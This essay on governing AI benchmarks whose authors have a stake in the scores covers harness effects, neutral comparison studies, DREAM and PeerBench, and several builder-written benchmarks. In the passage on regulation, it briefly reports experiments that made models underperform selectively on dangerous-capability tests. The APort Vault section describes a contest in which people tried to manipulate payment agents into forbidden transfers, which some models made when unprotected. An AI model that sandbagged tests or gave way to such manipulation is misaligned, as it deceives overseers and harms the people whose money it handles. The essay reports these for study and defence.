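# Governing AI benchmarks whose authors also build a tested system: independence, outside validation and maintenance

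## What a benchmark suite is and how its authors can have a stake in the scores

An AI benchmark is a standard test for comparing artificial intelligence systems. Its authors collect a set of problems, decide what counts as a right answer, give the same problems to several systems and publish the scores. Companies quote the scores when they release a product, and buyers and governments read them as evidence of what the product can do. Many benchmarks come from people who also build, sell or finance one of the systems under test, so they gain or lose from scores that depend on their own choices about how to measure.

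*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, defines a benchmark as a combination of test datasets and performance metrics that represents one or more tasks and that researchers share as a framework for comparing models. For a system that works through a job over many steps, this definition leaves out the software that runs the test and the place where the results appear, and both can affect what readers conclude. A benchmark suite that includes them has five parts. The tasks are the problems given to the system. The reference answers, also known as gold answers or ground truth, are the outputs that the author accepts as correct; in programming, automatic tests often take their place. The harness is the software that presents tasks to a system, gives it tools and limits, and collects its answers. The scoring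 rule turns those answers into a number, sometimes with a second language model acting as judge. The leaderboard is the public table of results.

### Testing a model and testing a platform

A language model on its own only produces text. A platform is a complete product, such as a coding agent, in which software selects what the model reads, carries out its commands and controls when to retry or stop. A benchmark's harness has to do all of this when testing a bare model, but a platform already does most of it.

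The difference is large enough to change which system ranks first. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which the model stayed the same and the surrounding software, or harness, changed. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-repair tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. Six leading models differed by only 4.9 points in the standard harness, about half the 9.5 points that Claude Opus 4.5 gained from the change of harness. On the related SWE-bench Verified, xAI's Grok 4 scored 58.6% with an outside harness and between 72% and 75% with xAI's own. These numbers come from public leaderboards and company reports, so other differences in set-up may explain part of the gaps.

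A more controlled test gives similar evidence. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) crossed four harnesses with several models on six benchmarks, with matched tasks, tool permissions and budgets. The ranking of the harnesses changed with both the model and the benchmark. A benchmark author who picks one harness for every model therefore probably helps some models more than others, perhaps without knowing which. Letting each company use its own harness allows a fair comparison of platforms but is a poor way to compare the models themselves.

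### First-party and third-party scores

A first-party score is measured by the maker of the tested system, and a third-party score by someone else. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for reporting flaws in AI systems, classifies testers who work under contract to the maker as second parties, between the two.

Readers can seldom compare a maker's score for its own model with an outsider's. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published results and found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. In 94 of the 181 groups of results where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold. That threshold does not account for sampling noise, and the count does not show whether makers or outsiders reported the higher scores. For the 180 pairs with both kinds of report,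 makers supplied none of the basic settings needed for a rerun, and outsiders supplied 16.6% of them.

A "third-party" score can also come from a company with a competing model. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) examined 248 sources that appeared after a model's release, and in 20 of them a company had scored its own model alongside other companies' models. The study labelled the scores for the other companies' models third-party, which is correct by the definition. But these comparisons are not neutral, because a neutral comparison would have to come from people who built none of the compared systems and have no stake in which one wins.

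### One benchmark from design to publication

A hypothetical company, Tern, sells a coding agent that repairs broken programs. One of its engineers writes a benchmark, RepairSet, because no public test covers the repairs her customers ask for. Her reason is good, but Tern has a stake in the scores because its agent will be among the systems listed in the results.

She first chooses the tasks. Suppose that Tern's agent repairs 80% of broken Python programs and 50% of broken Java programs, while its main rival repairs 65% of each. If RepairSet has 200 Python tasks and 100 Java tasks, Tern's agent scores 70% and the rival scores 65%. With the proportions reversed, Tern's agent scores 60% and the rival still scores 65%. Most of Tern's customers write Python, so the first mix is a natural choice for her, and she can defend it.

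Then she needs reference answers. Her own agent can draft them quickly, and she can write the automatic tests around its drafts, but then a rival's repair that works in a different way may fail. *BetterBench*, a set of quality criteria for benchmarks by Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, cites a warning from bioinformatics that the methods under evaluation should not create the gold standard. *SemVerBench* (2026) tests how models read the version rules of software packages. Language models proposed many of its questions, yet no model did significantly better on questions from its own maker's models. Google's Gemini scored 70.0% on questions from Google's models and 83.9% on those from other makers' models. But each model family had only 60 questions of its own, too few to confirm or rule out the ten-point advantage that one OpenAI model showed.

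The engineer next chooses which rivals to test. She leaves out one strong competitor because its licence is expensive, and tests another in the cheaper of its two versions. She knows every option in Tern's agent and tunes it as she would for a customer, but she installs the others from their manuals and keeps the default settings. The Grok figures above suggest how much a maker's knowledge of its own model can affect the score.

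RepairSet also uses a language model to mark how clearly a system explains its repair. If the engineer picks the model that runs inside Tern's agent, she introduces self-preference, the tendency of a judge model to rate its own answers higher than other judges do. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, all eight judge models ranked their own answers more favourably than outside judges ranked those same answers, and seven still did so after the researchers removed the marking guide. It is important to compare judges on the same answer, since a model may favour its own family's answers partly because they are better, as *Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses.

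After the first results, the engineer looks for mistakes in the benchmark. She reads through the 90 of 300 tasks that Tern's agent failed, because finding out why her product fails is her job, and finds nine in which the repair works but the test is wrong. She corrects those tests, and Tern rises from 70% to 73%. Her corrections are all right, but they widen Tern's lead from five points to eight because nobody reads the rival's 105 failures. Ten of those come from equally faulty tests on other tasks, and correcting them too would have raised the rival from 65% to 68%.

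An engineer who benchmarks her own product can also choose which run to report and when to publish. An agent's score can vary between runs. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reran one model on 15 tasks under an identical configuration, and its score rose from 0.733 to 0.867, a difference of two tasks. If the engineer reruns her product after a low score and stops after a high one, she can report a gain like this without changing anything. She can also hold RepairSet back until Tern's new version is ready, by which time her results for the rivals are some months old. If Tern loses badly, the company can decide not to publish, and nobody outside learns that the test took place.

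### Kinds of stake

Tern's engineer is an affiliated author, meaning someone who builds a tested system or who works for, owns part of or takes money from its maker. Her interest is plain because a higher score for the product helps her employer sell it. A company can have nearly the same interest even if none of its own products are tested. Iterate.ai, which sells AI systems to businesses, employs everyone who wrote *IBIB* (2026), a benchmark that ranks eleven systems from other companies, several of them competitors. *IBIB* discloses this and tests no Iterate product. Iterate therefore has no score of its own to inflate, but it may still gain if a competitor does badly.

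Funding gives a benchmark's author a less direct stake in the scores. The maker of a tested system may pay for a benchmark, as OpenAI did for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, or may supply free computing or early access to a model. Even an author with no product to promote then has a reason to keep the funder happy. Funding also tends to give the funder control. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that the leading AI companies largely decide what outsiders assess, who does the testing, who pays and what the public gets to see.

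Selling services to the maker creates a similar dependence, because an author who reports an unwelcome result may lose the next contract. But some commercial interests favour no particular system. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of language models on Australian clinical policy, has a single author, a general practitioner who also runs a consultancy. He declares that the consultancy could profit from the benchmark's visibility, so he has a reason to want striking results but little reason to favour any one model.

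A benchmark author who owns shares in a tested system's maker has a financial stake in its success, even if the two have no working relationship. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, notes that many experts hold equity in the companies they would examine, which complicates recruitment. It would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the audited company and require everyone else to disclose theirs.

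The hope of a job is the hardest stake to see because it leaves no payment or contract behind. *GUIDE-LLM*, a reporting checklist for behavioural and social scientists who use language models, asks researchers to disclose funding, free computing or model access, current and former affiliations, investments and relatives who work for a company, whether or not they think these mattered. In *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues had 80 experts vote on the checklist and kept only items that more than two thirds supported. The list does not mention jobs that researchers would like to have. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends the nearest remedy, a cooling-off period before someone may move between the auditor and the audited company.

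### Deliberate rigging and unintended tilt

Rigging means making a choice because it will distort the result. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) gives an example from Meta. Yann LeCun, formerly the company's chief AI scientist, told an interviewer that the results for its Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. This is only LeCun's account, but he was well placed to give it. Branford and Kraft concede that widespread intentional misconduct is hard, perhaps impossible, to prove.

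Most of what happened to RepairSet came from ordinary choices. The engineer chose tasks she knew, tuned the product she understood and investigated the failures she had to explain to her colleagues. Branford and Kraft argue more generally that benchmarking can do harm through normal practices, each of which is defensible on its own. A score tilted by such choices may look the same from outside as a rigged one, but it calls for a different remedy. The threat of exposure may deter someone who knows she is cheating, while an honest author with a tilted benchmark will sincerely sign any declaration of good faith. To catch the tilt, somebody with different habits and interests has to repeat the work, and that is often impossible. Eriksson and colleagues report that only four of the 24 benchmarks *BetterBench* assessed came with scripts for replicating the results.

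### Who relies on the scores

A bias of a few points matters because people other than the benchmark's authors use the scores. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators among the users of evaluation reports. Journalists use leaderboards to describe progress in the field. Investors see the scores in company marketing, and researchers may need a leading score to get a paper published.

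Regulators have also begun to depend on benchmarks. In their review, Eriksson and colleagues expect benchmarks to help determine, under the European Union's AI Act, whether high-risk systems are accurate and robust enough and which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. A developer that wants to avoid stricter rules may therefore prefer a low score on a test of dangerous abilities. The review describes experiments in which researchers got models to underperform selectively on such tests.

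The review by Eriksson and colleagues covers about 100 studies from 2014 to 2024 and sorts their criticisms into nine groups, including the commercial roots of benchmarks and the gaming of results. It finds that companies often introduce a new benchmark together with a new model, and that if the model becomes popular, the benchmark may become a standard regardless of its merits. It also finds that incentives differ, since academics need publications, companies need sales, and regulators need to know what a system will do in use. Eriksson and colleagues found the studies by following citations from well-cited critical papers, and they left out most papers that only propose a new benchmark. The review is therefore more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for estimating how often it does. It concludes that benchmarks cannot be the main source of assurance that policymakers want them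 to be, and that the field needs standard methods for judging which ones to trust.

There are three main positions on what to do about authors with a stake in the scores. The first would bar anyone with an interest in a tested system from writing, running or scoring the benchmark. The second would let builders write benchmarks, since they often know the work best, but only under binding safeguards that outsiders can check. The third would put the benchmark under the joint control of competitors, users and outside experts.

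## The case for keeping benchmark authors and tested systems apart

The argument for barring interested authors is older than today's AI benchmarks. Much of it comes from computational biology, where scientists have to choose among many competing programs for analysing genes and proteins. Norel, Rice and Stolovitzky (2011), in *The self‐assessment trap*, pointed out that journals and referees require anyone who publishes a new method to compare it with existing ones, which makes the authors "judge, jury and executioner" of their own work.

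Norel and colleagues surveyed 57 papers whose authors had assessed their own methods, and found none that presented a method as good but not the best. Most of the papers that reported the best performance measured it in only one or two ways. When authors used more than two measures, most of the new methods did not come first on all of them. Norel and colleagues concluded that authors often report results from the niche where their method is superior, sometimes without noticing and sometimes by hiding information or cutting corners.

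A run of wins does not prove bias by itself, because honest researchers will also report wins if they write up only the methods that improve on earlier ones. The finding about measures is stronger evidence, because it suggests that "best" often depended on a choice the author had made. Simply Statistics' *The self-assessment trap* (2011), a blog post about the article, gives an example from a genomics meeting where several speakers presented programs for matching short stretches of DNA to a genome. Every speaker's table ranked the speaker's own program first and a program called Bowtie second, so the blogger concluded only that Bowtie was the best.

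### What makes a comparison neutral

Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster (2013), in *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences*, turned the complaint into a definition with three criteria:

- The comparison is the main purpose of the article, which therefore does not set out to introduce a new method.
- The authors are reasonably neutral. Someone who published a new method six months ago is probably less neutral than a statistician who has often used several of the methods in consulting work.
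- The authors choose the methods, data sets and measures of performance in a rational way.

They also counted how often researchers publish such comparisons. From about 5,100 articles in seven journals between 2010 and 2012, they selected those on supervised classification, in which a program learns from labelled examples to sort new cases into categories. Of the 55 articles that compared at least two methods on real data, 43 introduced a new method and only 12 were pure comparisons. None of the 43 reported that the new method was worse than the existing ones, while five of the 12 pure comparisons named no clear winner.

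The 43 articles made more modest claims than those in the 2011 survey. Roughly a third claimed that the new method was better in general, another third claimed similar accuracy with some other advantage such as speed, and the rest claimed only that it did about as well as its rivals. Boulesteix and colleagues sorted the articles by their wording and acknowledge that this was subjective. Their survey is good evidence that authors rarely publish results in which their own method loses, but it cannot show how many points an author's stake in a method adds to its score.

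This position requires more than neutral authors, because an author with no stake can still fail the third criterion. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. It reports that the organisers picked five models and kept only questions that all five had failed. This puts the five at a disadvantage against any later model, even one of equal ability.

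### Why good faith is not enough

Boulesteix and colleagues trace much of the bias to how researchers normally develop methods. A researcher tries one version, looks at the results, changes something and tries again, often on the same data. This gradually fits the method to those data, so it performs better on them than it will on new data.

The effect can be large even when all the versions are equally good. Suppose that an engineer at Tern, the hypothetical company in the previous section, tries ten versions of her agent on the 300 tasks of RepairSet. Each version has a long-run success rate of 65% on such tasks, and the versions succeed or fail independently of one another. Each score then has a standard deviation of about 2.75 points, so the best of the ten will score about 69% on average. If she reports that version beside a single run of an equally good rival, hers will typically lead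 by about four points. Real versions of one product share most of their code and tend to succeed on the same tasks, so the gain would usually be smaller.

Something similar can happen across a whole field. Boulesteix and colleagues imagine ten teams that have the same promising idea, which does not work. Eight get disappointing results and publish nothing. The ninth sees an improvement by chance, and the tenth adjusts the method until it does well on the team's data. Readers see only the two favourable papers. Boulesteix and colleagues call the story a caricature but think milder versions are likely. This can happen without any team lying, and more honesty from the two that published would not reveal the other eight results.

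For these reasons they doubt that researchers can fully remove the bias in the medium term, even if most show good will. They propose instead that researchers who develop a new method show that it is promising and leave the real comparison to other teams. They compare this with medicine, where early trials suggest that a treatment may work and large later trials test whether it does. They argue that no medical journal would accept a world with only the early trials.

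In AI, the rule would let Tern publish RepairSet to show what its agent can do, but someone else would have to rank the competing agents. Supporters of separation can fairly say that disclosure is no substitute, because a reader who learns that the engineer works for Tern still does not know how many versions she tried, or what she would have published if Tern had lost.

### DREAM: organisers set the test and developers submit

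People other than the developers can also run the entire assessment. *Critical assessment in the age of AI* (2026) traces this approach to the Text REtrieval Conference, a series of contests that NIST runs for search software. The approach became prominent in biology through the Critical Assessment of Protein Structure Prediction, or CASP.

*Toward better benchmarking* (Boutros, Margolin and colleagues, 2014) recounts that in the early 1980s, developers of programs that predict the shapes of proteins tested their own work without blinding, and came to believe that they had essentially solved the problem. The first CASP, in 1994, tested such programs on blinded data and gave a very different picture. CASP's organisers use proteins whose structures experimenters have recently worked out but can keep secret for a while. Much later, the same kind of test showed how far Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2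 had moved ahead of older methods.

The DREAM challenges apply this approach to other problems in biology and medicine. The project began in 2006, and *From PhysioNet to foundation models* (2026) counts more than 60 challenges since it partnered with the research organisation Sage Bionetworks in 2012. Boutros and colleagues describe the usual design, in which the organisers choose the question, the data and the scoring rule, and divide the data into three parts. Developers use the first part, which includes the answers, to build their programs. During development, they can submit predictions for the second part and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The organisers keep the answers to the third part until the end and use them for the final ranking. Each team may enter only a few final predictions, so it cannot make hundreds of attempts and keep the luckiest.

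A 2022 challenge shows why the third part matters. Teams had to predict how strongly stretches of DNA would switch on a gene. According to *A community effort to optimize sequence-based deep learning models of gene regulation*, the leaderboard was open for the last six of the 12 weeks, and each team could submit up to 20 predictions a week. A team could therefore test its model up to 120 times, which gave it many chances to fit the model to the leaderboard data. But the leaderboard used only 13% of the test data, and the organisers kept the other 87% or so for the final models, which 28 of the more than 110 competing teams submitted.

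In some later challenges the developers never see the data. Ellrott, Buchanan and colleagues (2019), in *Reproducible biomedical benchmarking in the cloud*, call this "model to data". Each team packs its program into a container with everything it needs to run, and the organisers run it on data that stay in a protected system. DREAM used this method for a challenge on detecting breast cancer because the health-care providers that supplied the X-ray images did not allow redistribution. Over seven months, 57 teams submitted 310 models. The organisers also limited the size of the log files they returned, because a program could have copied patients' data into them.

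Organisers who hold the submitted programs can also correct the test more easily. In a challenge on the genetic make-up of tumours, the organisers improved their simulated tumours and scoring methods, then rescored the submitted programs. If RepairSet had worked like this, a correction to its faulty tests would have applied to Tern's rival as well as Tern.

Most of the people who recommend this design also run it. Gustavo Stolovitzky helped to develop DREAM, and he is an author of the 2011 article on self-assessment and of both accounts by Boutros and Ellrott with their colleagues. *Gene Expression Prediction by Soft Integration and the Elastic Net*, a paper by the best performer in an early DREAM challenge, praises the format as objective, but winners tend to favor the contests they win. The paper adds that the format is objective only while the answers remain hidden. CASP is more persuasive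 evidence because its results contradicted what developers had believed about their own programs.

### PeerBench: many authors who check one another

DREAM needs a central team that every competitor trusts. Wohnig and colleagues propose an alternative for AI models, called PeerBench, and have built a prototype. It divides the job among many validators, who write the questions, test the models and review each other's work. Companies give the validators access to their models, and a neutral server keeps the records and publishes the leaderboard. Validators register under a verified identity and put down a deposit, which they can lose for misconduct.

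A round lasts about a month. Each validator writes a private set of questions with a scoring rule and publishes a hash of them. A hash is a short code computed from a file that changes if the file changes, so the validator cannot later replace questions that a favoured model answered badly. The validator then gives every registered model the questions and publishes hashes of the answers too.

Next, a public source of random numbers selects some of the validator's questions, which she must reveal. Other validators check them against the hash and rerun them, and a large difference in the scores leads to an investigation. At the end of the round she publishes all her questions and answers, and nobody may use those questions for scoring again. Only models released before the validators began writing can take part, which keeps companies from training on the questions first.

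The validators also rate the quality of each other's question sets, and these ratings determine each set's weight. Suppose a model scores 60 on two fair sets and 90 on a third that favours it. A plain average gives 70. If the validators notice the bias and give the third set half the weight of the others, the average falls to 66, which is still six points too high. The scheme also rewards validators whose ratings are close to the final collective rating. This discourages careless reviewing, but it could penalise the only validator to spot a fault.

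Under its published rules, PeerBench separates authors from companies less strictly than DREAM does. Registration identifies each validator, but the rules do not exclude people who work for a company whose model is being tested. Wohnig and colleagues expect other validators to detect favouritism because a biased test set will give unusual scores. They leave the design of a collusion-resistant scoring system to future work.

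Wohnig and colleagues also want every model to run in the same sealed environment, with a signed record of all inputs and outputs. In their workflow, however, validators send questions to an access point provided by the company whose model is being tested, so the company could in principle recognise a test and treat it differently from ordinary use. Wohnig and colleagues mention containers as an option, which would bring PeerBench closer to DREAM, but the company would then have to let someone else run its model.

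### Finding neutral people and paying them

People who know a field well enough to test its products have often built one themselves. In *Towards evidence-based computational statistics* (2017), Boulesteix, Wilson and Hapfelmeier make the second criterion stricter. Neutral authors should favour no method and, as a group, have about equal experience with all of them. Boulesteix and her colleagues acknowledge that this is very difficult in practice. Blind contests also need a trusted third party to run them, and *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* reports that such contests have been rare in chemistry. Neutral experts are probably even scarcer in AI, because many experts own shares in the companies they would have to examine.

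The original wording asks only for "reasonably neutral" authors, which is easier to satisfy. *Sustained software development, not number of citations or journal choice*, a study of what predicts the accuracy of biological software, used the three criteria to decide which benchmarks to include. It took the second to mean that authors should not generally have helped to develop the tools they compared. Boulesteix and colleagues informally checked the publication lists of the people behind their 12 pure comparisons and saw no problem with those people's neutrality. So that field did have acceptable authors, though they produced far fewer papers than the developers did. Boutros and colleagues suggest permanent teams of benchmarking specialists who would move from topic to topic and work with experts in each. Each topic would then need fewer neutral people, since much of the skill lies in designing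 the test.

Outsiders may also run a product badly. A tester who has never used Tern's agent may leave an important option switched off and not realise that this lowered the score. Van Mechelen, Boulesteix and colleagues (2018), in *Benchmarking in cluster analysis*, recommend that testers spend the same amount of time installing, debugging and configuring each method. This prevents favouritism but can be unfair to products that take longer to learn. Boulesteix and colleagues accept that a method may do poorly under standard treatment and better when used by someone who understands the data.

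A challenge like DREAM largely avoids this problem because the developers prepare their own entries. If Tern sets up its agent and the rival sets up its own, neither can blame the organisers for a wrong setting. However, the result then depends partly on how much effort each company puts in, and a large company can put in more. That may be acceptable to a buyer who wants to know what each product can do at its best, but a buyer who will install the product from the manual might learn more from the inexperienced tester.

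It is less clear who would support independent comparisons. Boulesteix and colleagues complain that many journals find comparison studies unexciting, and that some implicitly exclude them, although readers value them. The Simply Statistics post is more positive about journals. Its author helped develop a public comparison tool for gene-measurement software and found that such tools take a lot of work, but that journals usually welcome papers about the results. The count of 12 pure comparisons against 43 papers on new methods fits Boulesteix and colleagues' account better, though it does not show whether editors rejected comparison studies or few people wrote them.

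Running the tests can also be expensive. When organisers run every entry themselves, they pay for the computing, and Ellrott and colleagues report that one DREAM challenge could lead to thousands of jobs costing several thousand dollars. In the breast cancer challenge, the organisers also paid for training the models. They did not know how many teams would enter, so they limited each team to two weeks of computing per round. Boutros and colleagues add that ordinary research grants are a poor fit for such projects, and that participants often have no funding for their time. PeerBench needs new questions every month because the prototype retires each set after one use. Wohnig and colleagues would cover the costs with modest submission fees and public money, and suggest that an existing neutral body such as NIST could host the service. If most of the money came from fees, the testers would again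 depend on the companies they test.

Neither design ensures that someone outside the companies will want to write a given test. Boutros and colleagues warn that a challenge may fail where too few developers work on a problem, or where nobody can supply reliable answers to score against. Under a strict ban, the customers for whom Tern's engineer wrote RepairSet might have had to wait some time for a neutral author, and would have had only the companies' own claims until then.

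## The case for letting builders write benchmarks under binding safeguards

If Tern could publish RepairSet itself, under rules that keep it from biasing the ranking, its customers would not have to wait for a neutral author. Supporters of this second position accept that a builder has an interest in the scores, but they care more about whether outsiders can check the work. They think a ban would exclude many of the people best able to write a realistic test.

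### What builders can offer

A company that runs a product sees what its users ask for. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents from the Chinese technology company Tencent, matches its mix of tasks to the company's internal breakdown of user requests. Only 10 of its 80 programming tasks ask for a bug fix, the main focus of public tests such as SWE-bench. In another task, written as a product manager's request, the agent must work out whether a new version of some checkout text sold more, without counting purchases made long afterwards. The request gives no cutoff, so the agent has to infer a sensible one from the files. Average scores on tasks of this type ranged from 0.08 to 1.00 across models. An outsider could invent such a task but would have trouble knowing how common such requests are.

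Builders can often pay for the work too. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) tested whether AI agents make payments that their policy forbids. He ran a public contest with $6,500 in prizes, in which people tried to talk an agent into such payments, and then replayed their 4,371 attempts on 14 models. The replay used about 2.3 billion tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. Testing does not always require much money, though. Iterate.ai's test of eleven systems needed only $245.99 of model use, although its staff also had to write 128 tasks.

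A builder may also be the first to notice what existing tests miss. Uchibeke argues that nearly all earlier tests measured whether a model declines a bad request, not whether anything would stop the resulting payment if the model complied. His company makes a product for that gap, which is probably why he noticed it.

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) treats the choice of developer as a trade-off. Developing an evaluation takes information and skills that AI companies may have and others lack, but a company that assesses its own model has a conflict of interest. The paper adds that the line between developing an evaluation and conducting it is not always clear. In principle, a builder could write a test and let someone else run it, which would keep much of the builder's knowledge and remove some of the conflict. For APort Vault, IBIB and the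 Tencent benchmark, the builder both wrote and ran the test.

The best argument for this position is that anyone can check an open test, whoever wrote it. If Tern publishes RepairSet's tasks, automatic tests and raw answers, its rival can rerun everything and has a strong motive to look for mistakes. Readers must take more on trust when a neutral author keeps the tasks private. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* criticises CursorBench for withholding its tasks, which the maker of the Cursor coding tool draws from users' real sessions. Outsiders therefore cannot rule out that the choice of tasks favours Cursor's own agent. By contrast, DevRev, which sells enterprise search and service software, published the data, harness and judging criteria of its Enterprise-Bench, along with records of its own runs, according to Compare the Cloud's *DevRev opens its enterprise AI benchmark to the industry*. DevRev's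 product started at the top of the leaderboard, and anyone can now submit a competing system.

### APort Vault: the founder tests his own product

Uchibeke founded APort Technologies, which develops the product his benchmark tests. The product checks each payment an agent requests against a written policy before any money moves. Uchibeke ran the same messages through the same models in a simulated bank, with and without this check. The main comparison covers three policies that allow some recipients and forbid others. Money went to a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs without the check and in none of 69,297 runs with it.

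He declares the conflict of interest and relies on three safeguards. The first is that a program determines the outcome by checking each recipient in the log of completed payments against the list of permitted recipients, so nobody has to judge whether a run failed. As an audit, he also had two language models judge the runs. One of them missed 35.6% of the forbidden payments that the log confirmed, so relying on it would have made his main numbers badly wrong.

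He also registered a plan under which the log would take precedence over the judges, and people would label about 300 runs to check the judges' accuracy. Uchibeke acknowledges that the labelling was not done in time. Without a registered plan, readers would probably never have known it was missing. The plan's timing is a weakness. Uchibeke states that he filed it and two later additions before the run was complete, which could mean after it began. The additions concerned wording and the list of models, so they are unlikely to have produced the zero, but an author who amends a plan during a run could have seen early results.

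The third safeguard is the public release of data and code. Uchibeke published all 225,964 completed runs, including those that count against his argument, with the scoring code and the script behind his tables. Readers can recompute the main figures but cannot easily repeat the experiment, because Uchibeke withheld the harness, arguing that a working attack tool is riskier to publish than the messages alone. Outsiders also cannot confirm that the local copy of the software he tested behaves like the service APort hosts. The copy agreed with the hosted service on all 100 sampled cases but was stricter than the published policy at one level.

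These measures leave little reason to doubt the count. But the benchmark counts payments to anyone not on the list, and the product refuses those same payments. A working product should therefore score zero almost by definition, so the result mainly confirms that these attempts found no bug and no way around the check. Uchibeke concedes this about a stricter level, where the policy allowed no payments at all.

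He also compared his product only with no protection, not with a competing product, which might also have scored zero. He acknowledges that the benchmark cannot show how often the check would block an ordinary payment from an honest customer, because it includes no such payments. To his credit, he prominently reports that five of the 14 models sent no money to a forbidden recipient even without the product, which is the best argument against buying it.

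### IBIB: the authors leave their own product out

Iterate.ai's benchmark, *IB²* (Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan, 2026), takes the opposite approach to its authors' conflict of interest by leaving out Iterate's own products. It ranks eleven systems from other companies on office work with documents, spreadsheets, charts, software tools and databases.

They do not think that leaving Iterate's products out of the table solves the problem. Iterate first built the tasks as an internal test for its own releases, so its staff developed the benchmark against Iterate's systems. The tasks may therefore reflect what those systems can do and how they do it, and a competitor with a different design could lose points for that reason.

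Their governance is still elaborate. They fix the weight of each answer when they write the task, before any system has responded. They never change a reference answer or scoring rule after seeing a company's response, and a digital fingerprint of the task set would reveal an unrecorded edit. When a response fails for technical reasons, the procedure for handling the failure has no information about whether the answer was right, so a tester cannot give a favoured system a second chance only when its answer was wrong.

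But the tasks and answers are secret. Readers can use a fingerprint to check that nobody has changed the tasks since the authors sealed them, but not to check that the tasks were fair. Stenstrom and colleagues accept that readers cannot refute results from a private test, and say their governance is therefore not a sufficient answer. Others can criticise or reuse the published procedure, but the ranking of the eleven systems remains open to the full objection.

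Two further facts, both of which the authors disclose plainly, make the ranking harder to trust. First, Iterate used up the tasks it had kept in reserve on these eleven systems, on the authority of one of its own employees. The authors therefore have no fresh tasks on which to confirm their finding that four of their seven groups of tasks no longer separate the best systems. Second, they did not consult or notify any of the companies before publication, or invite a response.

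### Tencent WorkBuddy Bench: the builder releases everything

Tencent released all 260 tasks of its benchmark, together with the harness, the grading tests and the reference solutions. It also tested its own products. Its model HY-3 competed with six models from other companies, and its coding agent, CodeBuddy Code, was one of two harnesses, alongside Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model has eight scores, one for each of four kinds of work in each harness. HY-3 did not come first in any of the eight rankings.

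| Kind of work | Main method of scoring | HY-3's rank of seven in CodeBuddy Code (its score; best score) | HY-3's rank of seven in Claude Code (its score; best score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Automatic tests | 4th (62.90; 74.43) | 5th (66.26; 77.90) |
| Web | Mostly model judges | 2nd (67.71; 68.14) | 2nd (66.43; 69.86) |
| Office | Fixed checks plus a model judge | 2nd (82.08; 82.37) | 3rd (80.08; 86.05) |
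| Security | Scoring programs | 5th (64.50; 76.32) | 4th (65.59; 80.86) |

CodeBuddy Code did not win either. All seven models, including Tencent's own, scored higher on the programming tasks in Claude Code, though one had an extra instruction there. Across all four kinds of work, Claude Code gave the higher score in 17 of the 28 comparisons. Tencent published these results anyway, which suggests that it wanted more than a flattering table.

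The comparison is still uneven. Tencent's model, HY-3, ran on its provider's own service, while the other six ran through third parties, whose settings can affect the scores. HY-3 also had an extra diagnostic run on the programming tasks with a different setting, which raised its score by 3.82 points in CodeBuddy Code and 1.92 in Claude Code. Tencent kept the lower scores in the main table, and the higher ones would have moved HY-3 up only one place, from fifth to fourth in Claude Code. But the paper reports no such run for the other models.

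HY-3 also ranked higher where model judges helped score the work. It came second or third on web and office tasks, and fourth or fifth on tasks scored only by programs. Judge bias towards familiar styles could cause this, but so could real differences in skill. In office work, fixed checks carry 70% to 95% of the weight in each task, so the judge can explain little of HY-3's higher rank there.

*Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* discloses most of these technical details but has no conflict-of-interest statement and does not say explicitly that HY-3 and CodeBuddy belong to the same company. Readers have to learn that from other sources, such as a press release of 6 July in which Tencent (2026) announced HY-3 and said that WorkBuddy and CodeBuddy already used it.

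### What each safeguard blocks and what it leaves

A safeguard is binding only if someone other than the author can notice a breach and impose a consequence. By that measure, the safeguards in all three cases were mostly voluntary. Uchibeke faced no penalty for the missing human labels beyond having to mention them. Conferences and journals could impose stricter terms by refusing papers that lack a registered plan, and leaderboards could do so by refusing entries without the necessary records. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) notes that a leaderboard's maintainer could ask for such records without waiting for companies to agree.

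**Disclosure** prevents an author from hiding a stake. *SlopBench* (2026) ranks models by how repetitive their writing is, and all three authors work for Slashy, which makes an email program with AI features. They disclose that email is one of the four kinds of writing tested, has the most scenarios, and gives the most complete results. This tells readers where to look for bias, but not whether there is any or how large it is. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that openness about how a benchmark was made would not end strategic design but would let others recognise and challenge it. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* points out that a paper could get full marks for disclosure and still have used the wrong benchmark for its question.

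**Excluding the author's own product** removes the most obvious temptation, to favor it, but the author can still harm competitors or, as at Iterate, build the test around a product that is not in the table. Buyers also learn nothing about the excluded product. Exclusion would make a benchmark like APort Vault pointless, because the author's product is what it tests.

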